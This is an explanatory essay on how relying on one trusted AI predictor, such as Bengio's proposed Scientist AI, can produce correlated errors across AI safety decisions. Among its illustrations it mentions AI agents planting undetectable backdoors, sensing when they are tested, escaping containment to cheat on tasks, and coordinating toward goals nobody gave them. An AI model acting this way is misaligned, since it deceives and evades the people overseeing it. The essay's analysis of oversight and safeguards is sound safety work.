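# Correlated errors from relying on one trusted AI predictor

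## What a trusted AI predictor is and which decisions rest on it

A trusted AI predictor is an AI system that answers questions with probabilities and has not been trained to bring about any outcome. For example, someone might ask how likely a new model is to leak private data after release, and it might answer 4%. Some researchers who worry about AI systems with goals of their own want people to consult such a predictor when deciding how to study, design and approve new AI systems.

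Such a predictor could be honest and still make systematic errors. If its probabilities are too low on one kind of question, every decision that depends on those questions is biased towards the same mistake. A team that gets most of its judgements from one source has few built-in safeguards against this.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Scientist AI, a proposal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have been developing since 2024, makes the problem concrete. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. The *world model* takes in observations and generates theories to explain them, each a set of statements about causes and effects. It gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data. The *inference machine* takes a question with its context, X, and a candidate answer, Y, and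 returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories. Suppose the chance of a data leak is 90% under theories with 70% of the weight and 10% under the rest. The answer is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%.

In the ideal case that number is the *Bayesian posterior*, which the rules of probability determine from a prior (what one assumed before seeing the data) and a fixed body of data. Each well-posed question then has one right answer, so the system cannot choose an answer for the effects it would have. It also keeps no memory between questions, and repeating a query gives the same result. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, compared the idea to a weather model, which has no stake in whether it rains.

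Most of what an AI can learn from is people's writing, and people lie, boast and guess. The design therefore keeps the record that someone wrote X separate from the claim that X is true, and trains the predictor to infer whether X is true. The most recent version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), also requires that developers never adjust the predictor according to what happened after people used its answers, because such training could reward answers that steer people.

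The 2026 paper calls the resulting predictor honest, meaning calibrated, fair and non-strategic. A predictor is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 10% of the events it gives a 10% chance occur. The paper acknowledges that such a predictor can still be wrong, because the prior may be bad, the data may be thin, all the theories considered may be far from the truth, and a neural network with limited computing power will only approximate the posterior.

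The uses that Bengio and his co-authors foresee include science and guarding against harm from other AIs. In science, the predictor works out which experiments would best distinguish between competing theories, people run them, and the results are added to the data. As a guardrail, it lists plausible readings of the safety rules before an AI agent acts and estimates the chance that the action would violate at least one of them. Software blocks the action if that chance is too high. The 2026 version also checks the predictor's own answers by comparing the log-odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the log-odds if it gives none. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A rise in the chance of harm from 0.5% to 1% adds about 0.7.) If answering would raise the log-odds by more than a set limit, the system gives no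 prediction. The same predictor estimates the harm in this check, so if it underrates some harm, the check will also fail to block its answers about that harm.

The last use, and the most important one here, is in AI safety. People who want to build more advanced AI would ask the predictor whether a superintelligent agent can be made safe and, if so, how. In practice, they would split this into many smaller questions about methods, tests and releases.

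### What exists in late 2026

Nobody has built a full Scientist AI. The 2025 paper laid out a short-term plan to fine-tune an existing language model into a guardrail, and a long-term plan to train a predictor from scratch so that it doesn't start out imitating people. The theory has advanced faster than the implementation. The July 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that sorts claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary by LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, describes proposed experiments to test the team's assumptions but reports no results from them.

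LawZero had about 40 staff in mid-July, according to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Its managers told him that the immediate goal was a tool to attach to other companies' models, and that they had not decided what the eventual product would be. Later that month LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components. In September LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. This is a large sum for a non-profit, but less than the cost of a true frontier-scale model, which Wiblin's summary of the April interview puts in the billions. Bengio told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that the group now aims for shorter-term goals because he expects trouble earlier than he used to. Be Giant's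 *How to keep AI in check?* gives 2027 as the date for the first working products, starting with the guardrail.

So a team that says today that it relies on a trusted predictor is relying on something else, most likely a language model fine-tuned to state probabilities. Evidence about how a full predictor would err has to come from language models, human forecasters and older decision aids, and it applies only as far as the causes of error are the same. For example, a lack of data about new kinds of systems would make prediction harder for all of these, including a full predictor, but Scientist AI's training, if it works, should remove the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

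### Why a team might prefer a predictor to AI agents

The obvious alternative is to hand alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) to AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal and could write and test a new training method overnight. Agents do more of the work, but the team then has to trust them. Bengio and his co-authors give the example of an agent whose proposed code for a future system contains a back door that nobody on the team can detect. In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio called letting untrusted AI design its successors the "most crazy, dangerous bet", partly because current systems can often tell when someone is testing them. By September 2026, he could also cite the cases in his *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, in which some agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and others coordinated towards goals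 nobody had given them.

The case for a predictor is strong because its test results can be informative. A predictor without goals makes errors where its data or theories are poor, whether or not anyone is watching, so if it does well on a fair sample of questions, it will probably do about as well on other questions of the same sort. An agent that works against its team will put its errors where the team isn't looking, so passing a test may mean very little.

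Wiblin mentions critics who think the approach would be less robust in practice than in theory and may arrive too late to matter. Bengio now wants to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which actions would probably achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. A team that automatically acts on the predictor's answers gives up some of the separation between forecasting and deciding.

The safety case also has a limit that matters for shared errors. The formal argument in the 2026 paper bounds the chance that training yields a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. It assumes that serious harm would take many errors in a coordinated pattern, and it leaves out "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" from too little data or compute. An error that runs through a whole class of questions fits neither description well, because the wrong answers line up without anyone coordinating them. A better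 approximation of the posterior would not help if the posterior itself were mistaken. Bengio and colleagues measure safety against what the data support, not against the world as it is, so a predictor that matched a mistaken posterior exactly would still meet their standard. *AI Safety* (2026) welcomes Scientist AI as one component of a larger arrangement and calls for independent verification and operational controls around it, which seems the right approach to this kind of error.

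### Forty decisions

Suppose a team makes 40 decisions with a predictor's help, including which training method to fund, which tests to skip for lack of time, and eventually whether to deploy. Twenty-eight of the decisions depend on questions about familiar kinds of AI system, and the other 12 on questions about a kind that nobody has built before. Suppose this new kind is a "pooled learner", a system whose copies keep learning after release and pool what they have learned every night. The predictor's data contain plenty of speculation about pooled learners but no record of one running.

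A *region* is a set of questions that share a feature. The 12 questions about the pooled learner form one region. A question can belong to several regions. For example, a question about whether the pooled learner will resist a cyberattack also belongs to the region of questions about security.

Errors within a region can be random or systematic. Suppose the team asks how likely the pooled learner is to fail a certain safety test, using ten different wordings, and gets answers between 3% and 8%. The variation among the answers is *random error*, and averaging them removes most of it. Now suppose that systems of this kind actually fail such tests about 20% of the time. All ten answers are too low, and so is their average. If the predictor's answers to the other questions about pooled learners are similarly optimistic, the team has a *systematic error*, which is an error in the same direction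 across a region. Averaging more answers does not remove it.

*Correlated errors* are errors that tend to occur together because of a common cause. For instance, if the papers in the predictor's data are too optimistic about pooled learning, the team will probably get too low a figure both when it asks about skipping a test and when it asks about deployment, and the two answers will look like separate pieces of good news.

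The way people use a predictor can add to the harm from its errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss problems it fails to flag. Psychologists have measured it in users of many such aids. For example, an engineer might see something odd in a log, remember that the predictor put the chance of a fault at 2%, and close the file. *Epistemic monoculture* occurs when many people form their beliefs from one source and so share its errors. If the head of training, the safety reviewer and an outside auditor have each asked the same predictor, they may feel independent, but their agreement should count as about one opinion.

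### The decision register

The team makes the 12 decisions at different times, and they may not look unusual when they are made. A team that learns in month ten that its predictor is unreliable on pooled learners will want to know immediately which decisions the predictor influenced, and memory is a poor guide to that. With little effort, the team can keep a register in which someone fills in one row for each decision when it is made. These are six rows from the imaginary team's register.

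| No. | Decision | Question asked | Probability given | Threshold applied | Region | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fund training method A over B | Will A beat B on the agreed honesty test within six months? | 71% | Fund A if above 60% | Familiar language models | Yes, at the next budget round |
| 11 | Skip a second round of attack testing on a minor update | Would a second round find a serious fault that the first missed? | 2% | Skip if below 5% | Familiar language models | Yes, until release |
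| 17 | Skip the test for hidden goals after pooling | Would the test find a goal that was absent before pooling? | 3% | Skip if below 5% | Pooled learner | Yes, until release |
| 23 | Fund one method of filtering what copies share | Will the filter stop at least 99% of planted bad lessons? | 88% | Fund if above 80% | Pooled learner; security | Partly: other filters lose a year |
| 31 | Pool overnight without human review | Will an unreviewed merge cause a serious fault within three months? | 1.5% | Go ahead if below 2% | Pooled learner | Yes, if the team keeps old copies |
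| 38 | Deploy the pooled learner | Will it cause serious harm within a year of release? | 0.8% | Deploy if below 1% | Pooled learner | No, once copies are outside the team's control |

The register should record the question word for word, together with its context. This matters more for a system like Scientist AI than for a human adviser, because the 2025 paper suggests asking some questions on the assumption that nobody will see or act on the answer, to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts. That assumption changes the meaning of "Will it cause serious harm?", and the team in row 38 does intend to act on the answer. Because the predictor keeps no memory between queries, the team can also use the exact wording to ask a corrected version the same question and see whether the answer has changed.

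Someone should write down the threshold before anyone sees the probability. Otherwise, a team that gets 6% may choose a threshold of 7% so that the result is acceptable. Comparing the probability with the threshold also shows how large an error would change the decision. The decision in row 38 would change if the correct probability were 1.2% instead of 0.8%, and few people would claim to tell those two apart for a system that nobody has built. Where the predictor declines to answer, the row should record that and give the guess the team used instead.

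Region is the hardest column to fill in, because the team has to choose the labels before it knows where the predictor is weak, and it may well choose the wrong ones. For example, the predictor might be weak on long time spans or on questions about groups of AIs, and half of the 28 familiar decisions might share that feature. Giving each row several labels helps a little. Recording the exact wording helps more, because someone can then re-sort all 40 rows by a feature that nobody had thought of.

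In the last column, a date or event is usually more useful than a yes or no, because most decisions can be undone for a while. An entry might read "until release", "until the old copies are gone" or "until the money is spent". In row 17, the team can run the skipped test before or after release, but it can use the result to hold the system back only if it runs the test before release.

The register will miss some of the predictor's influence. If an early answer made a design look hopeless and nobody proposed it, there was no decision to record. Noting the questions that led to no decision catches part of this. The register still serves its main purpose when the team doubts the pooled learner, because the team can sort by region, find the 12 relevant rows, and start with the decisions whose deadline for reversal is closest.

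## How one miscalibrated region spoils many decisions at once

One error in the predictor can reverse most of the 12 pooled-learner decisions in the imaginary team's register. Suppose the predictor is uniformly too optimistic about pooled learners, so that the true odds of trouble (the chance of trouble divided by the chance of no trouble) are twice what its answers imply. The four pooled-learner rows shown earlier would then change as follows.

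| No. | Decision | Probability given | With the odds of trouble doubled | Threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Skip the test for hidden goals | 3% | 5.8% | Skip if below 5% |
| 23 | Fund the filter | 88% | 79% | Fund if above 80% |
| 31 | Pool overnight without review | 1.5% | 3.0% | Go ahead if below 2% |
| 38 | Deploy the pooled learner | 0.8% | 1.6% | Deploy if below 1% |

One modest error flips all four decisions. Rows 4 and 11, which concern familiar language models, do not change.

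Here, a decision is *wrong* if the predicted probability and the correct one fall on opposite sides of the decision's threshold. If the team deploys at a true risk of 1.6%, it will probably see no serious harm, but the decision is still wrong because the team has taken a risk it meant to refuse.

### How many decisions go wrong together

If a team makes m decisions, each with probability p of being wrong, the expected number of wrong decisions is mp, regardless of how the errors are related. For the 12 pooled-learner decisions with p at 5%, that is 0.6.

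What changes is the spread around that average. Let r be the correlation between the errors in any two decisions. It is 0 if the errors are independent, and 1 if the two decisions are always right together or wrong together. The variance of the number of wrong decisions is then

mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)r].

Each of the m decisions contributes p(1 − p) on its own, for a total of mp(1 − p). Each decision also contributes rp(1 − p) for every other decision it is paired with. There are m(m − 1) such pairings, counting both directions, so together they contribute m(m − 1)rp(1 − p). Adding the two totals gives the formula.

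If each of 12 decisions has a 5% chance of being wrong, the variance in the number of wrong decisions is 0.57 when errors are independent and 6.84 when they are fully shared. Six or more decisions go wrong about once in 90,000 times with independent errors, while all 12 go wrong once in 20 times with fully shared errors.

Fully shared errors also make a clean record more likely. The team makes at least one wrong decision 46% of the time when errors are independent, compared with 5% when they are fully shared. Never having caught a predictor in a mistake therefore does little to show whether it makes very few mistakes or makes rare mistakes that happen all at once.

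Real errors will usually fall in between. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the predictor is badly wrong about pooled learners in general. If it is, each decision has an 80% chance of being wrong; otherwise, each has about a 1% chance. The average is still 5%, r is about 0.62, and the chance that six or more decisions are wrong is again about 5%. So one common cause is enough to make many decisions wrong at once, even if the errors don't match perfectly, as long as it has a strong effect when it is present.

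Making more decisions doesn't reduce the risk much when errors are correlated. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of the share of decisions that are wrong falls from about 6 percentage points with 12 decisions to 0.2 with 12,000. If the correlation between any two errors (r) is 0.3, the standard deviation never falls below about 12 points.

The number of simultaneous errors matters most when decisions back each other up. The test for hidden goals, the filter on what copies share, and human review of each merge exist partly in case the others fail. If each fails independently 5% of the time, all three fail together once in 8,000 times. If the team set up all three on the same mistaken advice, they could fail together once in 20 times.

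### Ten papers and one assumption

A similar problem arises when a team combines evidence about a single question. Before releasing a system, someone has to combine all the test results and papers into an *overall safety assessment*, a single estimate of how likely the system is to be unsafe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this estimate can be badly wrong even if every piece of evidence is sound. They are writing about plans to have AI agents do alignment research, but they set aside the possibility that the agents sabotage the work, so their argument carries over fairly well to an honest predictor.

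In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden objective). If the papers are independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if they all assume the same framework for understanding how AI agents behave, the true probability of scheming is much higher than it looks, because a flaw in that framework would undermine all ten.

To add illustrative figures to the example, suppose the team initially thinks the system is 50% likely to be unsafe. Each paper reports a test that a safe system always passes and an unsafe one passes half the time, so each pass favours safety by 2 to 1. If the team treats the ten passes as independent, together they favour safety by 1,024 to 1, and its estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.1%.

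Suppose all ten tests rest on one assumption that is 90% likely to be true, and an unsafe system passes every test if the assumption is false. Across 2,000 such cases, half with a safe system and half with an unsafe one, all 1,000 safe systems pass all ten tests. The assumption holds for 900 of the unsafe systems, and about one of those passes all ten by luck. It fails for the other 100, and they all pass. So about 1,101 systems pass every test, and about 101 of them (9%) are unsafe.

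A team that deploys only when the chance of an unsafe system is below 1% would deploy at 0.1% and refuse at 9%. The 9% takes into account that ten passes in a row are a reason to suspect that the tests can't detect the problem. Without that adjustment, a 10% chance that the papers are worthless and a 50% chance that the system is unsafe in that case would give about 5%.

Even a hundred more papers of the same sort would leave the figure at 9%. If the team instead investigated the assumption and became 99% confident in it, the figure would fall to about 1%.

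Bowkis and colleagues trace correlations like this to three sources: the AI systems that do the research, which share weights and training data; the people who review it, who share biases; and the methods and concepts that everyone uses. They also warn that the correlations can be hard to see, because papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated. Correlations can also appear suddenly. For example, if the next agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at the same moment.

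A team could try to simplify the problem by relying on a few key papers. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, it would then have to trust whoever chose the papers, and in our case that might well be the predictor. They also mention that safety engineers have proposed using Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how claims depend on one another. Such a diagram would have given the right answer above, but only if someone had included the shared assumption.

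A predictor close to Bengio's ideal should do better than a person who multiplies the evidence, because it averages over many theories, including some in which the assumption is false. But this helps only if the predictor gives those theories about the right weight. The predictor can take the shared assumption into account if the team asks one question about all ten papers together, but a team that asks ten separate questions and combines the answers itself repeats the original mistake.

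### Choosing the plan with the best forecast

Using forecasts to choose between options creates a further problem. Suppose the team asks how likely each of several research plans is to succeed and funds the one with the highest forecast. Every forecast contains some error, and a plan is more likely to come top if its error is in its favour. The chosen plan will therefore tend to do worse than its forecast, even if the forecasts are right on average. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

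The size of the effect depends on how many options there are and how close they are in value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report that with three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the forecasting error. If the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 73%. (Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.) With 30 equally good options, the disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in lukeprog's LessWrong essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

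A biased region makes this worse, because it affects which plan the team chooses. Suppose the team compares 20 plans, each with a true 60% chance of success, and chooses the one with the highest forecast. If the forecasts have only random errors, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest will average about 69%. That is too optimistic, but every plan is equally likely to be chosen. Five of the plans involve pooled learners, so the team chooses one of those 25% of the time.

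Now suppose the predictor also overrates those five plans by 5 points. The average winning forecast rises to about 72%, and the team chooses a pooled-learner plan 69% of the time. If the predictor overrates them by 10 points, that share rises to 95%. A bias no bigger than the ordinary noise is enough to send most of the funding to the region where the predictor is least accurate.

In this example the team is too optimistic but no less likely to succeed, because all the plans are equally good. But the forecasts would be the same if the pooled-learner plans had only a 50% chance of success and the predictor overrated them by 15 percentage points. The team would still choose one of those plans 69% of the time, and each time its chance of success would be ten percentage points lower than with any other kind of plan.

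Noise alone can have a similar effect if some forecasts are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines choosing between ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are unreliable, and the highest is 60. Someone who picks the box labeled 60 gets 45 coins instead of 50. A team's forecasts about new kinds of system are like the unreliable labels.

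Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each forecast as uncertain evidence and combine it with prior expectations, which pulls high forecasts down. An exact Bayesian posterior already includes this adjustment, so an ideal predictor with a good prior would not suffer from the optimizer's curse. A real predictor only approximates the posterior, so it will still suffer somewhat. The adjustment also requires the team to know how reliable the forecasts are in each region. If the team pulls all 20 forecasts towards 60% by the same proportion, the highest forecast becomes more realistic, but the team still chooses the same plan.

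### Experiments that nobody runs

The team may try a plan that the predictor overrates and learn from the failure, but it probably won't run an experiment that the predictor underrates, and so won't find out that the forecast was wrong.

This is a form of the *selective labels problem*. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as the difficulty of evaluating a decision method when the data come from the system one hopes to improve. For example, a court that jails a defendant until trial never learns whether he would have turned up if released. Records of released defendants can't fill the gap, because the court released the ones it considered safe.

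Suppose researchers propose 100 experiments to look for serious faults, 60 in familiar language models and 40 in pooled learners. Each experiment has a 20% chance of finding a fault. The predictor correctly forecasts 20% for the familiar models but only 3% for the pooled learners. The team runs any experiment with a forecast of at least 5%, so it runs all 60 on the familiar models and finds about 12 faults, as forecast, but runs none of the 40 on pooled learners and misses about eight. At the end of the year, reviewers can check only the 60 forecasts for experiments the team ran, and those forecasts look very accurate.

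The team would probably notice if the predictor had overestimated the fault rate instead. If it had given 40% for the pooled-learner experiments, the team would have run all 40, found about eight faults instead of 16, and started to ask why. So the errors that last are disproportionately underestimates, which lead the team not to look for faults and are worse for a safety team. To discover such an error, the team has to run some experiments that the predictor rates as unlikely to find a fault. Running ten of the 40 would find at least one fault 89% of the time if the true rate was 20%, compared with 26% if the predicted 3% was right.

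Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry about the same sort of narrowing across whole fields. They surveyed how scientists hope to use AI. One hope is for an "Oracle" that digests the literature and suggests hypotheses, which is close to the scientific use that Bengio and his co-authors have in mind for their predictor. Messeri and Crockett fear that such tools will lead to *scientific monocultures*, in which one way of producing knowledge displaces the alternatives. Scientists could then fall for an *illusion of exploratory breadth*, believing that they are exploring all testable hypotheses when they are exploring only those that suit their AI tools.

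The team with 60 experiments could easily have this illusion, because it is busy and gets a steady flow of results, and nothing in them shows that 40 experiments are missing. A team that consults a different source may run the missing experiments for its own reasons and publish the faults, but this is unlikely to happen if every team consults the same predictor.

Messeri and Crockett offer an argument rather than a measurement of what AI has done to science, and some of their support comes from older changes in method. For example, as social scientists ran more studies online, self-report measures became more common than behavioral ones because they are easier to collect that way. This is reasonable evidence that convenient tools change which questions people study. It is weaker evidence of how much a predictor would narrow a team's research, since a predictor could also suggest experiments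 that nobody had considered. The effect would depend largely on whether the team used it mainly to generate ideas or to reject them.

### When everyone uses the more accurate ranking

Sharing a predictor can do harm even if no region is unusually bad. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

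The firm that hires first benefits from the algorithm's accuracy. If the second firm also uses the algorithm, it has to take the algorithm's second choice because the top candidate has gone. If it uses its own evaluator instead, its first choice will often still be available. In many models, an independent first choice is better on average than the second choice from an equally accurate shared ranking. A slightly more accurate algorithm doesn't make up for the difference.

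The theorem assumes this preference for an independent first choice, and also that the second firm does better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would do better if neither used it.

The loss from sharing an algorithm may be modest. In one example with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired is about 4% lower than with human evaluators, and in another with three firms, each firm's expected result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. But if a bad hire can cost a firm more than the hire brings in, sharing turns an overall gain into an overall loss in some versions of the model. In other versions, sharing does no harm. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of ranking, it makes no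 difference whether the rankings are independent. In another version, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better with the same ranking as its rival than with an independent one of equal accuracy. And if the algorithm is accurate enough, everyone is better off using it.

The closest parallel in AI safety is two teams choosing different research projects from the same list. If both ask the same predictor, the second team gets the predictor's second choice, and neither team chooses a good project that the predictor underrates. The model also applies to a single team. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a committee hiring two people, which can either take the top two from one ranking or meet again the next day and make a new ranking of the remaining candidates. If independence is valuable in their sense, the committee should meet again. Similarly, a team with money for two projects might choose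 one with the predictor and the other with a panel of people who haven't seen the predictor's answers, provided the panel is about as accurate. The model has little bearing on whether to release a particular system, because nobody is choosing from a shrinking list.

### Is it enough to make fewer errors on average?

Someone who favours a single predictor could reply that accuracy still matters most. Suppose the alternative is 12 human advisers, one for each pooled-learner decision, each wrong 10% of the time. They will make 1.2 wrong decisions on average, twice as many as a predictor that is wrong 5% of the time. Correlation between errors doesn't change these averages. If 12 small mistakes do 12 times as much harm as one, the team should use the predictor.

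The reply is less convincing when many mistakes at once are much worse than the same mistakes spread out. If the advisers' errors are independent, six or more of them are wrong about once in 1,850 times, compared with once in 20 for a predictor whose errors are fully shared. Suppose each wrong decision does one unit of harm, and six or more together do an extra C units. The predictor and the advisers are then equally good when C is about 12. The extra harm from wasting a research budget might well be less than that, but it would be far greater if a dangerous system were released after every safeguard had failed.

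This comparison makes the advisers look better than they are, since people who read the same papers and talk to each other every day don't make independent errors. A shared error is also easier to repair, but only after the team discovers it. Once the team knows that the predictor is too optimistic about pooled learners, it can go through the 12 rows together, whereas it would have to find each adviser's mistake separately.

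The reply also depends on where the predictor is accurate. If it is wrong on 2% of the 28 familiar decisions and 20% of the 12 pooled-learner ones, its overall error rate is 7.4%. That is better than the advisers' 10%, but on pooled learners it is wrong twice as often as they are. The reply is probably right about most of the 40 decisions. It is weakest for decisions the team can't undo, such as row 38, and for groups of safeguards that need to fail independently.

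### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Finance had a similar problem in the years before the 2008 crisis, when investors around the world depended on the same few rating agencies to judge how risky securities were. Many investors didn't understand the models behind the ratings, and laws and investment rules often restricted what they could buy based on those ratings. In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, MacKenzie (2011) uses documents and 87 interviews to reconstruct what went wrong.

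Banks bundled home loans into mortgage-backed securities and sold them in slices. The safest slices, rated AAA, had first claim on the borrowers' payments, while lower-rated slices, such as BBB, took losses sooner. Banks then bundled slices from many of these securities into new ones, called ABS CDOs, and sliced those too. A new security made from BBB slices could be mostly AAA, on the theory that the BBB slices were unlikely to fail together.

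Standard & Poor's rated such bundles with a program called CDO Evaluator. MacKenzie compares the three-year default probabilities that the program assumed in June 2006 with actual defaults by July 2009 among American subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007. (Subprime loans go to borrowers with weaker credit.) These are five of the ten grades.

| Rating | Assumed three-year default probability | Actual share in default by July 2009 | Actual divided by assumed |
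|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | about 12 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | about 190 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | about 330 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | about 115 |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% | about 76 |

The periods don't match exactly, because some of the securities were more than four years old by then and others less than two, but the mismatch can't explain errors this large. The assumed probabilities were too low at every grade, so spreading money over several grades didn't protect investors from the error.

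The agencies also misjudged how likely the securities were to fail together. Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same type, and Moody's used a similar figure. (This correlation is a setting inside a statistical model, not the r above, but raising it also makes joint failures more likely.) Each agency rated between 85% and 95% of all CDOs, so nearly the whole market depended on much the same guess. The agencies had little evidence for it because so few of these securities had ever defaulted. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that Standard & Poor's chose 0.3 partly to be consistent with the figure it already used for companies in the same industry.

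Around 2006, a few specialists at one agency estimated the correlation from the underlying mortgages at about 0.8. They knew their method was crude, and rating these securities was not their job, so they never wrote it up.

The agencies also made a mistake like the one with the ten papers. The original securities already mixed mortgages from different parts of the country, which protected them against a local fall in house prices. The agencies gave credit for that and again for mixing the securities, although most of the remaining risk came from a nationwide fall that would affect them all.

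Money then flowed to the securities whose risk had been underestimated. Because the ratings made bundles of BBB slices (a type of ABS CDO) look so safe, building them was very profitable, and by 2005–6 they absorbed about 90% of new BBB slices of subprime securities. An interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made the business unviable. The new buyers replaced specialist investors who used to spend a week examining a security before buying it, and the market lost an independent check on the quality of the loans. By early 2010, over 80% of the ABS CDOs issued in 2007 had met the contractual definition of an event of default. The International Monetary Fund had estimated the losses on ABS CDOs at $290 billion.

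The parallel with a trusted predictor is imperfect because the agencies had a motive to be generous. The securities' issuers paid for the ratings and could go to another agency. A predictor without goals wouldn't have that motive, although the people using it might. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that the AAA slices were on average 12.1% larger than an agency's own model implied. The model's direct results were more accurate than the published ratings, so people's adjustments made the errors worse. MacKenzie thinks fees were only part of the explanation, and points out that critics at the time generally did not see 0.3 as too low.

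The failure had another cause, which would affect even a predictor with no stake in the outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, finance professor Uday Rajan explains that the models for predicting loan defaults ignored a change in how lenders behaved. Lenders had less reason to find out things that didn't appear in a credit score, such as how secure a borrower's job was, so a given score no longer meant what it had in the older data. A safety team could cause the same kind of change. If the predictor learned from carefully reviewed systems, and the team then skips careful reviews because the forecasts are reassuring, those forecasts will be too optimistic about the systems the team builds next.

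## Finding the questions on which the predictor is likely to be wrong

In row 17 of the imaginary team's register, the predictor gave a 3% chance that a test would find a hidden goal after pooling. Suppose an exact calculation from the same data would have given 6%, and such tests in fact find something 20% of the time. More computing would raise the answer only to 6%. The predictor could also have misunderstood the question, counting only goals that the system acts on when the team meant any goal.

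The team can work out which questions are exposed to each kind of error, even though it can't see the 6% or the 20% when it asks. The theory behind Scientist AI helps because it treats the two kinds of error separately.

### Three gaps

The *computing gap* is the difference between the trained predictor's answer and the exact Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues expect it to shrink with more training, and their design also lets the system work longer on a question. A quick answer comes straight from the neural network. For a slower one, a component called the Explainer generates statements relevant to the question, such as "merged copies share their faults". The network estimates how likely the statements are to be true, and the system averages over the results. If the quick answer to row 17 is 3% and the slow one is 6%, the team has found a computing gap. Both answers may still be wrong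 if they agree, because they rely on the same network.

The *evidence gap* is the difference between the posterior and what actually happens. Suppose everything known about merging models fits two theories, that merging dilutes faults and that it spreads them. The test in row 17 finds something 2% of the time under the first theory and 20% of the time under the second. If the prior and the data leave 78% of the weight on dilution and 22% on spreading, the posterior is 0.78 × 2% + 0.22 × 20%, or about 6%. That is the right answer given the data, even if faults in fact spread. But if they do spread, every other answer that depends on merging will be too optimistic as well, because it uses the same weights.

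The theoretical guarantees are weaker here. Bengio and colleagues argue that as informative data accumulate, the posterior approaches the one that unlimited data would produce, provided the predictor can express the correct theory and the data keep adding information about how causes work. They leave open whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise a particular hazard.

The *meaning gap* is the difference between the question the team meant and the one the predictor answered. In row 38, the team asked whether the pooled learner would cause "serious harm" within a year, and meant to include a large data leak. Suppose the chance is 0.8% if "serious harm" means only physical injury and 4% if it also includes such a leak. The team deploys if the predictor uses only the narrow reading, without saying so, and answers 0.8%, but not if it gives that reading 70% of the weight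 and answers about 1.8%.

The second predictor has what Bengio and colleagues call *semantic coverage*, meaning that it does not confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data do. They assume that enough data and computing will produce this, mainly because a misread claim would fit badly with paraphrases, translations and measurements about the same thing. This argument seems reasonable for old words but weaker for new ones such as "pooling". Nobody has measured anything about a running pooled learner, so little in the data fixes what the word means.

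### Epistemic caution

A predictor shows *epistemic caution* if it rarely gives a probability near 0 or 1 when the posterior is less extreme. Let ρ be a small number, say 2%. The predictor fails on a question if it answers below ρ/2 (1%) when the posterior is above ρ (2%), or above 1 − ρ/2 (99%) when the posterior is below 1 − ρ (98%). It is epistemically cautious if, for every such ρ, the share of questions on which it fails falls towards zero as training continues.

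Bengio and colleagues prove that their predictor has this property, but the proof depends mainly on the assumption that the predictor converges to the posterior. This means that the share of queries on which the two differ by more than a certain margin falls to zero, and the margin also shrinks to zero. Every failure of caution involves a difference of more than ρ/2, so once the margin is smaller than that, failures must be rare too. We would have to build a real network to find out whether it converges in this way.

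The definition also leaves out some errors that matter to the team. A low answer can count as a failure, at any ρ, only if the posterior is more than twice the answer. Doubling the odds of trouble always less than doubles its probability, so if the predictor differed from the posterior by the bias that flipped all four decisions in the previous section, none of the four answers would count as a failure. The convergence assumption eventually excludes such errors, but it is stated in percentage points, and the decision in row 38 depends on a fifth of a point.

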